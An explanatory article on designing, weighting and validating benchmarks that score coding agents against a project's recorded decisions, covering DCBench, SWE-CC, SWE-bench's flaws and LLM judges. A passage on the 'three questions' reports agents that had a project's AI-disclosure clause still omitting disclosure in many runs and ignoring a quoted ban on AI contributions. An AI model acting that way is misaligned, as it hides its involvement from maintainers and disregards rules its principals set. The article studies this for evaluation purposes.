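# Scoring coding agents against a checklist of project decisions: design, weights and validity

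## Why a patch can pass its tests and still break project decisions

A decision-compliance benchmark is a set of programming tasks that measures whether a coding agent follows the choices a software team has already made about its code, such as which date picker to use or which downloads to log. Older coding benchmarks run the agent's code to check that it behaves as the task requires. A patch can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because code can behave as required without following the team's choices.

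A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools for working on software. Such agents inspect a project's files, edit the source code, run tests and open pull requests with little human help, according to *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026). The files are stored in a repository, which also keeps the history of every change. For each task the agent submits a patch, the set of code changes it proposes. A diff lists those changes line by line. On the hosting site GitHub, a contributor usually sends a patch as a pull request with a description, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code.

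### How a test-based benchmark marks a task as solved

Most of the older benchmarks are modeled on *SWE-bench*. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. Each one they kept had to be merged, resolve a GitHub issue (typically a bug report or feature request), and edit the project's test files.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the human fix. The grading program then applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of functional tests, which run the code and check its behaviour. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the human fix, so it catches patches that break something else. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent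 sees neither set. The task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial bug fix therefore scores the same as no valid patch.

The tests that fail on the old code came with the human pull request. Someone wrote them to confirm that change, so they cover what that person thought worth checking. The remaining tests were already in the project. Both sets usually miss a choice that doesn't affect the program's visible behaviour.

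Test-based grading also has faults unrelated to project decisions. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a human-filtered subset of 500 tasks, but it stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Every frontier model it tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory. OpenAI then recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where the pass rate of frontier models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Citing the two reversals, Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* for a norm that no leaderboard should appear without a record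 of how people audited it.

In one flawed task from the Verified audit, taken from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name was an arbitrary choice in one person's solution and the issue never mentions it, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. A project may also have no test for a rule it has written down. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a widely used web framework. Django's documentation tells contributors to check true-or-false values in their tests with `assertIs`. An agent's patch used `assertTrue` instead, passed the entire test suite and counted as resolved.

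A second Django case is less clear-cut. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace an issue about duplicate database results. An early human patch added a call to `distinct()`, passed all the tests and was merged. Developers later reverted it because the call mishandled duplicates on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. Nearly ten years on, reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()` instead. When Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to a recent agent, it also chose `distinct()` and passed every SWE-bench test. A test run against PostgreSQL might have caught the fault, so part of the problem is limited test coverage. The researchers accept that more tests would help, but argue that reviewers also weigh performance, maintainability and consistency with the rest of the code, which are hard to check by running code.

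### What a project decision is, and where teams keep one

The `assertIs` rule is a project decision, a choice a team has made about how it builds its software, beyond what the task description asks for. These decisions range from which database to use to how to word a commit message (the short note attached to each saved change), and teams keep them in very different places.

The most formal place to record a project decision is an architecture decision record. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post by the software architect Michael Nygard, introduced the format. Each record is a text file of one or two pages, stored in the repository, that gives the decision and its context, status and consequences. Nygard wanted to help newcomers, who can only accept or change an old choice blindly if they don't know the reasons for it. Such records tend to cover large decisions.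 *Lore* (2026) points out that decisions about a single function, such as how it handles errors or retries, are far more numerous and are the ones teams most often lose.

Many smaller rules are in contributor guides. Truong and colleagues extracted 1,759 separate rules from the documentation of 12 Python projects, and built a benchmark called SWE-CC from the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check. Only 12 of the 823 closely resembled a rule in another project. Some rules contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. General good practice is therefore a poor guide to a particular project's rules.

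Teams that use coding agents often write instructions for them in files with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Shanto and colleagues sampled 1,000 repositories that had received pull requests from agents and found such files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. These instructions can conflict. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections by hand and found divergent guidance in 16.1% of them. Dawarich, a location-tracking application, has one instruction file that prescribes the formatter Prettier for its JavaScript and another that prescribes Biome. Anyone building a benchmark that scores formatting in Dawarich would first have to establish which file the team meant agents to follow.

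A repository's rules can also be scattered across several files. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found rules about AI-written contributions in contributor guides, pull request templates, instruction files and separate policy files. In llama.cpp, a program for running language models, the file written for agents, AGENTS.md, specifies which work an agent must refuse or hand to a human. The contributor guide and pull request template contain the requirements to disclose AI help and verify the change, so an agent that reads only AGENTS.md misses them.

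Other decisions are not in any rulebook. Yu and colleagues mined decisions from code review threads, where one comment may contain several decisions and a single decision may be spread over several pull requests. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (Dillon and Varanasi, 2026) deals with decisions that teams record outside the code, in product management tools, design documents or wikis. Some decisions have no record anywhere. In *The ADR Your Agent Never Read*, Pan describes a team that rejected a redesign after a long meeting. The reasons survive only in an expired chat thread and the memories of two engineers, one of whom has left. Each new agent session starts without those reasons and may propose the redesign again.

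### One task worked through

Dillon and Varanasi built the Decision Compliance Benchmark (DCBench) to measure this problem. They work at Brief, a company whose retrieval system supplies agents with recorded decisions. The benchmark compares an agent that has this system with a baseline that doesn't. All 8 tasks concern one small web application.

TASK-001 is to add a button that exports data from an analytics dashboard as a CSV file. Users should be able to pick a date range, preview the number of records and download the file, and the button should sit beside the existing filters. The prompt includes nothing about logging, which date picker to use or how to style the button, though the team has made a decision on each.

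| Decision | Points | A working export that ignores all three | The baseline agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap the export in `withAuditLog()` | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Use `DateRangePicker`, not the deprecated `CalendarRange` | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Give the button the `secondary` style, for actions that only read data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **0** | **3** |

In the export that scores zero, the agent looks for a date picker, finds `CalendarRange` in an old import on the notification preferences page, and copies it. It gives the button the `primary` style, which the team reserves for actions that change data, and sends the file to the user without logging the download. The code compiles. The user can pick dates, see a count and download the right rows, and the patch passes a functional test that compares the downloaded file with the database. But the company would fail an audit under SOC 2, a security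 standard for service providers, because the application keeps no record of who exported what.

The baseline agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with full access to the codebase but none to the recorded decisions, did better. It built a preview of the record count and an export dialog in 16 turns and about 150 added lines. It earned 2 points for using `DateRangePicker`, which it found already in use on the dashboard, and 1 point for choosing the `secondary` button style. It did not wrap the export in `withAuditLog()`. Brief's *46% to 95%* attributes the miss to the codebase, which contains the function but nothing to show that every export must use it.

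Each row of the table is an item, which is one decision as scored in one task. The audit-log decision comes up in three DCBench tasks, so it accounts for three of the benchmark's 18 items. Dillon and Varanasi call the decisions they score gotchas because they chose ones that an agent would be likely to get wrong without extra information. An item's check is the procedure that marks it passed or failed. DCBench's checks mainly search the diff for text patterns. For example, `withAuditLog` in an added line points to a pass, and an import of `CalendarRange` points to a fail. A functional test could also have checked the audit item by running an export and looking for a new log entry. An item's weight is the number of points it carries, which in DCBench ranges from 1 for a style convention to 3 for compliance or security.

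Decision compliance is the points earned divided by the points available. With wᵢ for the weight of item i, and pᵢ equal to 1 if the item passes and 0 if it fails:

decision compliance = Σ(wᵢ × pᵢ) / Σwᵢ

For the baseline on TASK-001, this gives (3×0 + 2×1 + 1×1) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 3/6, or 50%. Counting the items equally would have given 2/3, or 67%. Over all 8 tasks, the weights sum to 41 and the baseline earned 19 points, or 46%.

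Partial credit separates the baseline's patch from the one that earned nothing, whereas a rule like SWE-bench's would fail both because each fails at least one item. But a partial score doesn't show which items a patch failed. An agent that logged the export but got the date picker and the button wrong would also score 3/6, and a company facing an audit would much prefer that patch to the baseline's.

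### Three questions people put to the score

Readers can interpret a figure such as 46% as showing whether the agent obeys rules it has, whether it finds rules that exist, or whether its patch is fit to merge.

An agent must have a rule before we can measure whether it obeys it. SWE-CC's Consolidated setting gathers a project's rules into one local file and instructs the agent to read it. Similarly, Yang and colleagues pasted the relevant clause into AGENTS.md. With the clause included, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 77% of runs, up from 37%. Quoting a ban on AI contributions had almost no effect. Three of the four agents never refused the work, and the fourth refused in 3 of 30 runs. The samples are small, but missing information can't easily explain such a high failure rate among agents that had the clause.

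To measure whether an agent finds rules, the benchmark has to leave them where the project keeps them. In SWE-CC's Native setting, agents are told where the policy documents are and prompted to consult them, yet they looked for them in only 28.9% of runs. Yang and colleagues left the repository untouched and gave no such prompt. Their agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations happened in runs where the agent never opened it. Given what happened with the quoted ban, these counts don't show that opening the file would have prevented most of those violations. In SWE-CC, too, giving agents the rules raised compliance by only 8.75 percentage points on average, from roughly 57% to 66%.

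Maintainers judge the whole patch when deciding whether to merge it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests, and they would have rejected many that passed SWE-bench's tests. A checklist can also miss functional errors. None of the three items in TASK-001 covers the contents of the CSV file, so a patch could score 6 of 6 and still export the wrong rows. A maintainer might also merge a patch that scored 5 and fix the button style afterwards.

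The benchmark's setup determines which of these questions a score answers. In TASK-001, the baseline agent was not told the audit-log rule and had no access to the product tool that contained it. Its zero on that item is therefore no evidence of disobedience and weak evidence about how well it searches. If Dillon and Varanasi had put the rule in the prompt, the same 3-point item would have measured obedience. If they had put it in a contributor guide inside the repository, the item would have measured whether the agent looks for rules and then follows them.

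## Choosing the decisions and building the tasks

Dillon and Varanasi invented the company behind TASK-001, along with its application and rules, so they knew exactly what the team had decided and how much of that an agent could find in the code. Builders of other benchmarks get the decisions from contributor guides, code review, maintainers or the instruction file they want to test. The choice of decisions affects the score a great deal. If a builder looks for decisions that agents miss, an agent that rarely breaks a decision in ordinary work can still score low.

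### Planting decisions in an invented application

Dillon and Varanasi wrote DCBench's small application, Prism Analytics, from scratch in Next.js, a framework for web applications. It contains the sort of code found in a real product, including login checks, helpers for splitting long lists into pages, a library of interface components and functions for audit logging. Dillon and Varanasi recorded 15 decisions in Brief's product, outside the repository, and added some background about users, customers and competitors. They then chose eight tasks to cover a range of difficulties and types of decision. Each task has two or three gotchas, and together the tasks use 12 of the 15 decisions.

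| Task | What the agent has to build | Scored decisions (weight) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASK-001 | CSV export on the dashboard | Audit log (3), `DateRangePicker` (2), button style (1) | 6 |
| TASK-003 | Pagination for the list of users | `withAuth` and input validation (3), cursor pagination (2) | 5 |
| TASK-004 | Notification preferences page | Digests only, no instant notifications (2), feature flag (2) | 4 |
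| TASK-006 | Dark mode toggle | `@t3-oss/env-nextjs` for environment settings (3), tests beside the code (1) | 4 |
| TASK-008 | Bulk delete for administrators | Audit log (3), button style (1) | 4 |
| TASK-009 | Search endpoint | `withAuth` and input validation (3), cursor pagination (2), Drizzle for database queries (2) | 7 |
| TASK-012 | Rate limiting | `withAuth` (3), no changes to the frozen login code (3) | 6 |
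| TASK-013 | Audit log viewer | Audit log (3), `ShimmerSkeleton` loading display (2) | 5 |

The `withAuth` function checks who is making a request. With cursor pagination, the server returns one page of results and a marker, the cursor, which the client sends back to get the next page. A feature flag lets a team turn a feature on or off without changing the code.

The audit-log and `withAuth` decisions each appear in three tasks, worth 3 points each time. Together they account for 18 of the 41 points, so the total depends heavily on these two decisions. The paper is also inconsistent about severity. The text lists two blocking decisions, five important ones and five informational ones, but the task table gives 3 points to four decisions, 2 points to six and 1 point to two.

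Dillon and Varanasi deliberately left misleading code in the repository, such as the old `CalendarRange` import in TASK-001. TASK-008 has a less obvious example. Its prompt includes a request to log the deletions, and the codebase has two functions that could do it. The baseline agent used `createAuditEntry`, which doesn't record how many rows an action affected and doesn't fit the compliance report's format. The team had decided to use `withAuditLog`. In TASK-003, the baseline agent found the existing pagination helpers, concluded that the users endpoint already had pagination, and changed nothing.

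When a benchmark's designers plant the decisions themselves, nobody can dispute what was decided, and the designers can control which decisions an agent could work out from the code. A newly written application also can't have been in the training data of an older model. But no real team has worked under these decisions. A real team might have dropped some of them, or made exceptions that an invented record doesn't contain. Dillon and Varanasi say the decisions reflect patterns they observed in real engineering teams, but a set of 15 can't establish how common each pattern is.

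### Extracting rules from contributor documents

For SWE-CC, Truong and colleagues used rules published by the 12 Python projects behind SWE-bench Verified. They assigned each project to a separate agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a written procedure to follow. One of the researchers reviewed the list of pages before extraction began, and the extracted rules before the agent classified them.

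The agent built the list of pages by going through each project's developer documentation at a fixed version. It kept any section with a rule that a diff, a commit message or a newly written file could break. It left out installation help, guidance for maintainers and advice on reviewing other people's work. A script added files that the documentation's menus don't link to, such as pull request templates and AGENTS.md. The script fetched the raw text of these files because templates often have instructions in comments that don't appear on the rendered web page. Without those comments, a rule can seem to mean the opposite.

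The agent then broke the text into single rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. For example, the documentation of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has the sentence "Keep the first line 71 characters or less". The resulting rule is that whenever the agent makes a commit, the summary line must have at most 71 characters. The agent also kept the original sentence, its location and any nearby text that allowed an exception. This step produced 1,759 rules, which then went through three filters:

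- **Evidence.** A checker must be able to decide the rule from something it can open: the finished files, a comparison of the code before and after, or a log of what the agent did. If a guide tells contributors to write clearly and doesn't define "clearly", a human reviewer can still apply the rule, but a program has nothing to test.
- **Scope.** The rule must govern something the agent does, and the run must produce the evidence. A rule about replying to reviewers fails because the benchmark has no review discussion. A rule for first-time contributors fails because nothing in the run settles whether the agent is one. Duplicates also drop out here.
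- **Requirement.** The rule must be mandatory, since an agent may have good reason to ignore a recommendation.

The evidence and scope filters removed 770 rules, leaving 989, and the requirement filter removed another 166, leaving 823. Truong and colleagues had the agent decide the type of evidence first, because it had let through rules that depended on human judgement when it started with scope.

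The wording of a rule doesn't always show whether it is mandatory. SymPy limits the summary line to 71 characters and Django limits it to 72. SymPy's limit counts as mandatory, but Django's counts as a recommendation because the surrounding documentation permits exceptions. A politely worded rule still counts as mandatory if it names one exact command or format and the documentation allows no alternative.

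When two statements within one project differed in strictness, Truong and colleagues used the stricter one, since an agent that satisfies it satisfies both. They fixed this policy before classification began because case-by-case decisions had been inconsistent. Conflicts between projects need no such policy, because the benchmark scores each patch only against its own project's rules. However, people writing the checks could get them wrong by relying on general habits. For example, Django's convention is to write commit subjects in the past tense with a full stop, whereas the convention in most projects is to use the imperative without one.

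This procedure produces rules whose sources anyone can look up, but it favours certain kinds of decision. Documentation, language style and testing account for two-thirds of the 823 rules. Large architectural choices are harder to reduce to a condition and a required behaviour. The number of rules also depends on how much a project has written down. Matplotlib, a plotting library, contributes 167 rules and 34 of the 500 tasks, while Django contributes 78 rules and 231 tasks. An average over all the runs therefore reflects Django's rules far more than matplotlib's.

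The tasks also came from a separate source, SWE-bench Verified, and 304 of the 823 rules didn't apply in any of the 8,000 runs. SymPy has 27 rules for special procedures, most of them about how to retire an old feature, and only two applied in any run. SWE-bench Verified consists of bug fixes, and developers usually retire a feature in a separate pull request. The runs therefore can't show whether agents would follow the unused rules. This problem is much smaller in DCBench because Dillon and Varanasi matched decisions to tasks by hand, though that gave them more influence over the result.

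### Code review, maintainers and instruction files

Code review records more project decisions than a contributor guide does, because reviewers object to particular pieces of code and often explain why. Yu and colleagues extracted 10,885 candidate decisions from review discussions for their benchmark, SWE-Shield. They matched some of these decisions to issues, which gave 2,458 pairs, and human annotators kept 1,787. For *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also started from review comments, but rebuilt each requirement as a new task in a different repository. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering the original fix, but the maintainers of the second repository may never have made the decision that the benchmark attributes to their project.

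Asking maintainers directly avoids that problem. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), open-source maintainers wrote tasks and criteria for their own repositories and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Maintainers can include standards that appear in no document or review thread, but the time this takes keeps a benchmark small, and FrontierCode has only 150 tasks.

Tessl, a company that makes tools for testing agent skills, derives the checklist from the skill, which is a folder of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. Tessl's *Generate-Eval-Scenarios (Skill-Based)* has an agent list every instruction in the skill and guess why the author included it. Tasks should preferably test instructions that express a preference among several options, then those that give the agent new knowledge, and lastly reminders of things it probably knew. Every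 criterion must trace back to an instruction, and the checklist leaves out general quality. The score can therefore show whether a skill changes what an agent does, but not whether the instructions were any good, because an agent could score full marks by following a bad one.

### Testing a candidate decision

A decision from any of these sources can still make a bad checklist item. Before scoring it, a builder should confirm that it is in force, applies to the task, is mandatory and leaves evidence, and that a working solution could plausibly break it. The audit-log decision in TASK-001 meets all five conditions.

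The decision is in force because Dillon and Varanasi say so, which is enough for an invented team. In a real project, the builder would have to check that nobody had reversed it. A builder who relied on the first review of Django's `distinct()` patch, for example, could have recorded an obsolete decision. Yu and colleagues compare the code before and after a reviewer's suggestion to see whether the contributor adopted it. That comparison ends with the pull request, so it can miss a later reversal.

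The decision applies because its recorded text covers all data export endpoints, and TASK-001 adds one. It is mandatory because the record marks it as blocking. Following it leaves evidence in the diff, a call to `withAuditLog`. Finally, a working solution can break it, as the baseline's unlogged export showed. He and colleagues require a demonstration of this kind for every task. They write one patch that passes the functional tests but breaks the requirement, and another that satisfies both. They also reject a requirement if every plausible fix would satisfy it.

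The same decision is a weaker item in TASK-008, where the baseline lost 3 points on it. Both the paper and Brief's account describe it as a rule about data exports, and TASK-008 deletes records without exporting anything. The team may well want deletions in the same log, but an agent that had read only the recorded rule could reasonably have concluded that it didn't apply.

TASK-006 has a similar problem. One of its decisions is to use the package `@t3-oss/env-nextjs` for environment settings, which are values such as server addresses that a program reads from outside its code. The baseline stored the user's choice of theme in the browser, which requires no environment setting, and lost 3 points for not using the package. In SWE-CC, a rule whose condition never arises is inapplicable and doesn't affect the score. Removing these two items for both setups would raise the baseline from 19 of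 41 points to 19 of 35, or 54%, and change the score with Brief from 39 of 41 to 33 of 35, or 94%. The gap would shrink from 49 percentage points to 40.

A prompt can also give away the decision it is supposed to test. The TASK-003 prompt includes a request to return a "next cursor", and one of the task's two scored decisions is to use cursor pagination. An agent following this request would make most of that decision without knowing the team's rule. The TASK-009 prompt likewise mentions validating the search input and using the existing database setup, both of which overlap with scored decisions. Tessl guards against this by comparing each criterion with the task description and rewriting the description where they overlap.

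### What selection does to the score

Even a set of sound items can give a misleading total, depending on why the builder chose them. Dillon and Varanasi picked gotchas they thought the agent was likely to miss, and they acknowledge that they designed the decisions and tasks "to create a measurable gap" between the two setups. They describe the result as a best case for a tool like theirs. The baseline honoured 9 of the 18 items, so they predicted misses correctly about half the time. If they had predicted better, the same baseline agent would have scored lower.

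An invented example shows how far such a score can be from an agent's performance in ordinary work. Suppose a month of tasks brings up 200 items and the agent honours 180 of them, or 90%. A benchmark builder marks 30 of the 200 as likely misses. The agent breaks 15 of these and 5 of the other 170. If the builder draws 18 items from the marked 30, the agent will score about 50%. A tool that prevented every miss would then raise the benchmark score by about 50 percentage points, but the rate for the month's work by only 10.

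A model's score can depend heavily on which tasks are in the set. In FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues report scores for the hardest 50 tasks, the hardest 100 and all 150. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 13.4%, 34.3% and 51.8% on these sets in June 2026. If every task counts equally, it must have scored roughly 87% on the easiest 50.

The effect may also explain a remark in a guide on Tessl's site that hand-written test tasks often score higher than generated ones because they target documented failures. If someone writes a skill to fix a certain failure and then writes a task around that failure, the skill will look useful even if the failure is rare.

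Choosing hard items still makes sense for anyone who wants to rank agents or detect a tool's effect on a limited budget, because they need items that some agents fail. If two agents both use `DateRangePicker` every time, that item adds 2 points to each total and doesn't help distinguish them. In the invented month, a random draw of 18 items would contain fewer than two misses on average. A tool that prevented all of them would improve the score by one or two items, and the difference could easily go undetected in a benchmark that small.

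That justifies including hard items, but the resulting percentage still isn't a rate for ordinary work. Choosing items because one agent failed them in a trial run also biases the ranking against that agent. Another agent that fails just as often, but in different places, will look better.

A builder can get both kinds of information by sampling ordinary decisions as well. The first step is to take a run of recent tasks from the project's history and list every decision that applies to each, before any agent attempts them. Tessl's *Evaluate skill quality using scenarios* describes a similar source of tasks: users can test their instruction files on real tasks from their own commit history. The builder then marks the items that look hard, draws a sample from the marked items and another from the rest, and reports the two rates separately. The hard items can tell agents apart. The two rates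 together also give an estimate for ordinary work, with h as the share of all listed items that the builder marked as hard:

overall compliance = h × (rate on hard items) + (1 − h) × (rate on the other items)

In the invented month, h is 30/200, or 15%. The agent honours 50% of the hard items and about 97% of the others, so the formula gives 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 97%, which is 90%. The estimate doesn't depend on how well the builder spots hard items, because a builder who marks them badly will find more misses in the other group.

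Compiling the list of decisions takes the most work. In SWE-CC, about 23 written, mandatory and checkable rules applied to an average run, while DCBench scores two or three decisions per task. A complete list for even a few dozen ordinary tasks could run to hundreds of items, and someone who knows the project would have to confirm that each one applies.

Control items take less effort to add. The tool under study shouldn't affect results on these items, because the agent can already find what it needs in the code. Dillon and Varanasi treat TASK-012 and TASK-013 as controls, and both setups earned full marks on them. This is evidence that the checks can pass the baseline's work, but it doesn't show how often ordinary work involves a decision the agent can't find.

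These two controls are also imperfect, because one item in each depends on a decision (`withAuth` or the audit log) that the baseline missed in other tasks and that the paper's table lists as only partly visible in the code. If Dillon and Varanasi labelled the tasks as controls after seeing that the baseline passed them, equal scores were guaranteed. Builders can remove that doubt by publishing the labels before the first run.

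In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers judged whole patches rather than checking them against decisions chosen beforehand. They gave the main reason for each patch they would have sent back: a failure of the core function, damage to other code, or poor code quality. They also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged and accepted only 68% of them, so METR reported the agents' results relative to that figure. A checklist builder could use the same method to find out which decisions reviewers raise and how often, but the reviewers would have to name the specific decision each patch broke, because "code quality" is too broad a category.

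## Writing checks that pass good patches and fail bad ones

Each checklist item needs a decision, a task and a check. The check can pass a patch that breaks the decision (a false pass) or fail one that follows it (a false fail). The final percentage doesn't show either error, so builders have to look for both before they publish a score.

### One text pattern, five patches

In this constructed example, modeled on the text patterns that Dillon and Varanasi use in DCBench, a project decision requires every data export to go through `withAuditLog()`. The check passes a patch if the text `withAuditLog` appears anywhere in its added lines.

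| What the patch does | Honours the decision? | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `withAuditLog()` around the new export | Yes | Pass | Correct |
| Exports without logging and adds the comment `// TODO: use withAuditLog` | No | Pass | **False pass** |
| Imports `withAuditLog` but never calls it | No | Pass | **False pass** |
| Calls the team's existing helper `runExport()`, which calls `withAuditLog` in a file the patch doesn't change | Yes | Fail | **False fail** |
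| Adds a CSV option to a route that existing code already wraps in `withAuditLog` | Yes | Fail | **False fail** |

The pattern classifies one of the five patches correctly, but these cases are deliberately awkward. In real runs, most patches would probably either contain a plain call or not mention the function, and the pattern handles a plain call correctly.

Searching for `withAuditLog(`, with the opening bracket, would avoid matching the comment and the import in the table, although a commented-out call would still pass. But no search of the added lines can score the last two cases correctly, because the evidence is in code the patch doesn't change. Many reviewers would also prefer the patch that calls `runExport()` to the one that passed, since it reuses the team's helper.

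Patterns meant to catch mistakes have similar faults. If an agent moved an old page that imports `CalendarRange` to a new folder, the diff could list that import as an added line, and the patch would fail for a choice the agent didn't make.

### What each kind of check can see

| Kind of check | What it can examine | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Lines in the diff | Very cheap to write and run | Passes a mention that does nothing; misses indirect calls and existing code |
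| Program that inspects code or actions | Whole files before and after, commit messages, the log of the agent's commands | Dozens of lines of code per rule, but cheap to run | Applies the rule too widely; relies on a rough sign of the required property |
| Executable test | What the code does when it runs | A working environment and a test for each item | Misses choices that don't change behaviour; rejects valid designs it didn't anticipate |
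| LLM judge | Any text that fits in its prompt | At least one model call per item, sometimes over a very long log | Accepts partial work; adds requirements of its own |
| Human reviewer | All of the above, and unwritten standards | Minutes to hours of skilled work | Disagrees with other reviewers |

Truong and colleagues turned each of SWE-CC's 823 rules into a program, 43 lines long on average. The program looks for anything the rule applies to, such as a commit or a changed file, and tests each one it finds. If it finds none, the rule is inapplicable. Scoring a whole run takes about a fifth of a second or less on a laptop.

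Each program also defines which code the agent is responsible for. A formatting rule covers only the lines the agent changed, but under a consistency rule, an agent that edits a function is also responsible for its documentation. A similar definition would fix the last case in the constructed example, because the program would read the whole route around the changed lines and find the existing wrapper. For the patch that calls `runExport()`, it would also have to follow the call into another file.

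Only 294 of the 823 programs determine exactly whether the agent followed the rule. The rest check for a visible sign that it did. For Django's rule that commit subjects be in the past tense, the program accepts a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. It agreed with a human reading on 3,647 of 3,661 commits. Other signs are less precise. For example, the machine-learning library scikit-learn has a rule for estimators, the classes that learn from data. The program treats any new class with a `fit` method as an estimator, so it can include classes the rule doesn't cover.

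Two software engineers audited 150 of these programs and accepted 87.2%, after weighting for the size of each project's rule set. They disagreed mostly about whether a program applied its rule too widely. Truong and colleagues didn't correct or remove any programs after the audit, so roughly one in eight of the 823 probably has a fault.

Programs can also check the log of what an agent did. In SWE-CC runs that fixed the bug, 50.3% of the violations occurred during the work, such as committing without first running the tests, and a check of the final patch would miss them. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also scores the order of steps. An agent told to reproduce a bug and then fix it fails if it does these in the wrong order, even if its final code is perfect.

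When a run doesn't contain the evidence a check needs, Truong and colleagues withhold the verdict and leave the rule out of the compliance rate. Many of their code-quality rules need a type checker or a full test run, and the programs could grade only 27% of the cases where a rule in that category applied. In DCBench's TASK-009, Dillon and Varanasi marked the baseline's use of the Drizzle database library as unclear, because the patch might have contained raw database commands, but still gave it 0 of 2 points. If they had withheld the verdict, the baseline would have scored 2 of 5 on that task instead of 2 of 7.

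An executable test could handle all five patches in the constructed example by running an export and looking for a new log entry. However, DCBench's application has a second logging function, `createAuditEntry`. If both functions write to the same log, a test that only counts new entries would pass either one. The test should therefore also check that the entry includes the number of affected rows, which `createAuditEntry` leaves out.

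Tests can't distinguish between two designs that behave identically. One FrontierCode task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that sends warnings to the standard error stream. For warnings that span several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the stream. The output is correct, but Lu and colleagues count this as a failure because someone may later change where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, which would split the message in two.

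Tests can also be too specific, like the pylint test that required the name `get_annotation`. For open-ended tasks, Lu and colleagues have an LLM adapt the tests, or parts of the application, to the names and structure in the agent's patch before running them. This should reduce false fails, though a mistaken adaptation could hide a real fault. They also run the agent's own tests on the original code, where those tests must fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug.

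Human reviewers can catch a check's mistakes only if their instructions let them. DCBench had one reviewer, who didn't know which setup had produced each patch and whose compliance scores came within 5% of the automated ones. But Dillon and Varanasi had asked the reviewer to apply the same pass and fail patterns as the script. The agreement shows that the script ran as intended, but it's weak evidence about false passes and false fails, because a person who applies a faulty pattern will repeat its mistakes. A better test would give the reviewer the recorded decision and the whole repository without the patterns.

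### How reliable LLM judges are on single criteria

Many decisions are too loose for a program to check and don't change the code's behaviour, so an LLM judge or a person has to check them. Several groups have compared LLM judges with people on yes-or-no criteria like those in a checklist.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 2,458 items, each pairing an AI output with one criterion. Of these, 843 concern coding agents and use tasks from OctoBench, a benchmark of how well agents follow instructions. For these items, the judge has to read the log of a whole coding session, averaging 49,400 tokens (word fragments). Hired annotators and an internal group labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4%. They settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The work took about 500 hours, or roughly 12 minutes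 per item.

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a judge passes criteria that the output meets and how often it fails criteria that the output doesn't meet. Random guessing scores 50%. On the coding items, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, while human labels averaged 90.5% when measured against the final settled labels. On research reports, which are much shorter, the best judge scored 94.7%. Stronger models have come out since, so current judges may do better. But Peng and colleagues had first removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a less carefully edited checklist would be harder to judge.

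The judges made two main types of error. They accepted partial work as complete, which produces false passes. For example, a judge might treat the unused `withAuditLog` import as proof of logging. They also added their own requirements, which produces false fails. A judge might insist on a certain event name when the decision doesn't mention one. On coding items, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient. The three models' errors overlapped by only about 21% on average, so changing the judge changes which patches fail.

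The way a builder runs the judge also affects its verdicts. When Peng and colleagues put four or five coding criteria into one call, every model they tested did worse, often by more than 10 points. A prompt demanding strict and complete satisfaction raised one weaker model's score by 11.8 points and lowered a stronger one's by 9.2. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, and voting can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

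For the same reason, consistency is poor evidence of accuracy. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks beyond bug fixing, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 510 criteria five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. But a judge that always mistook an unused import for a call would also be consistent.

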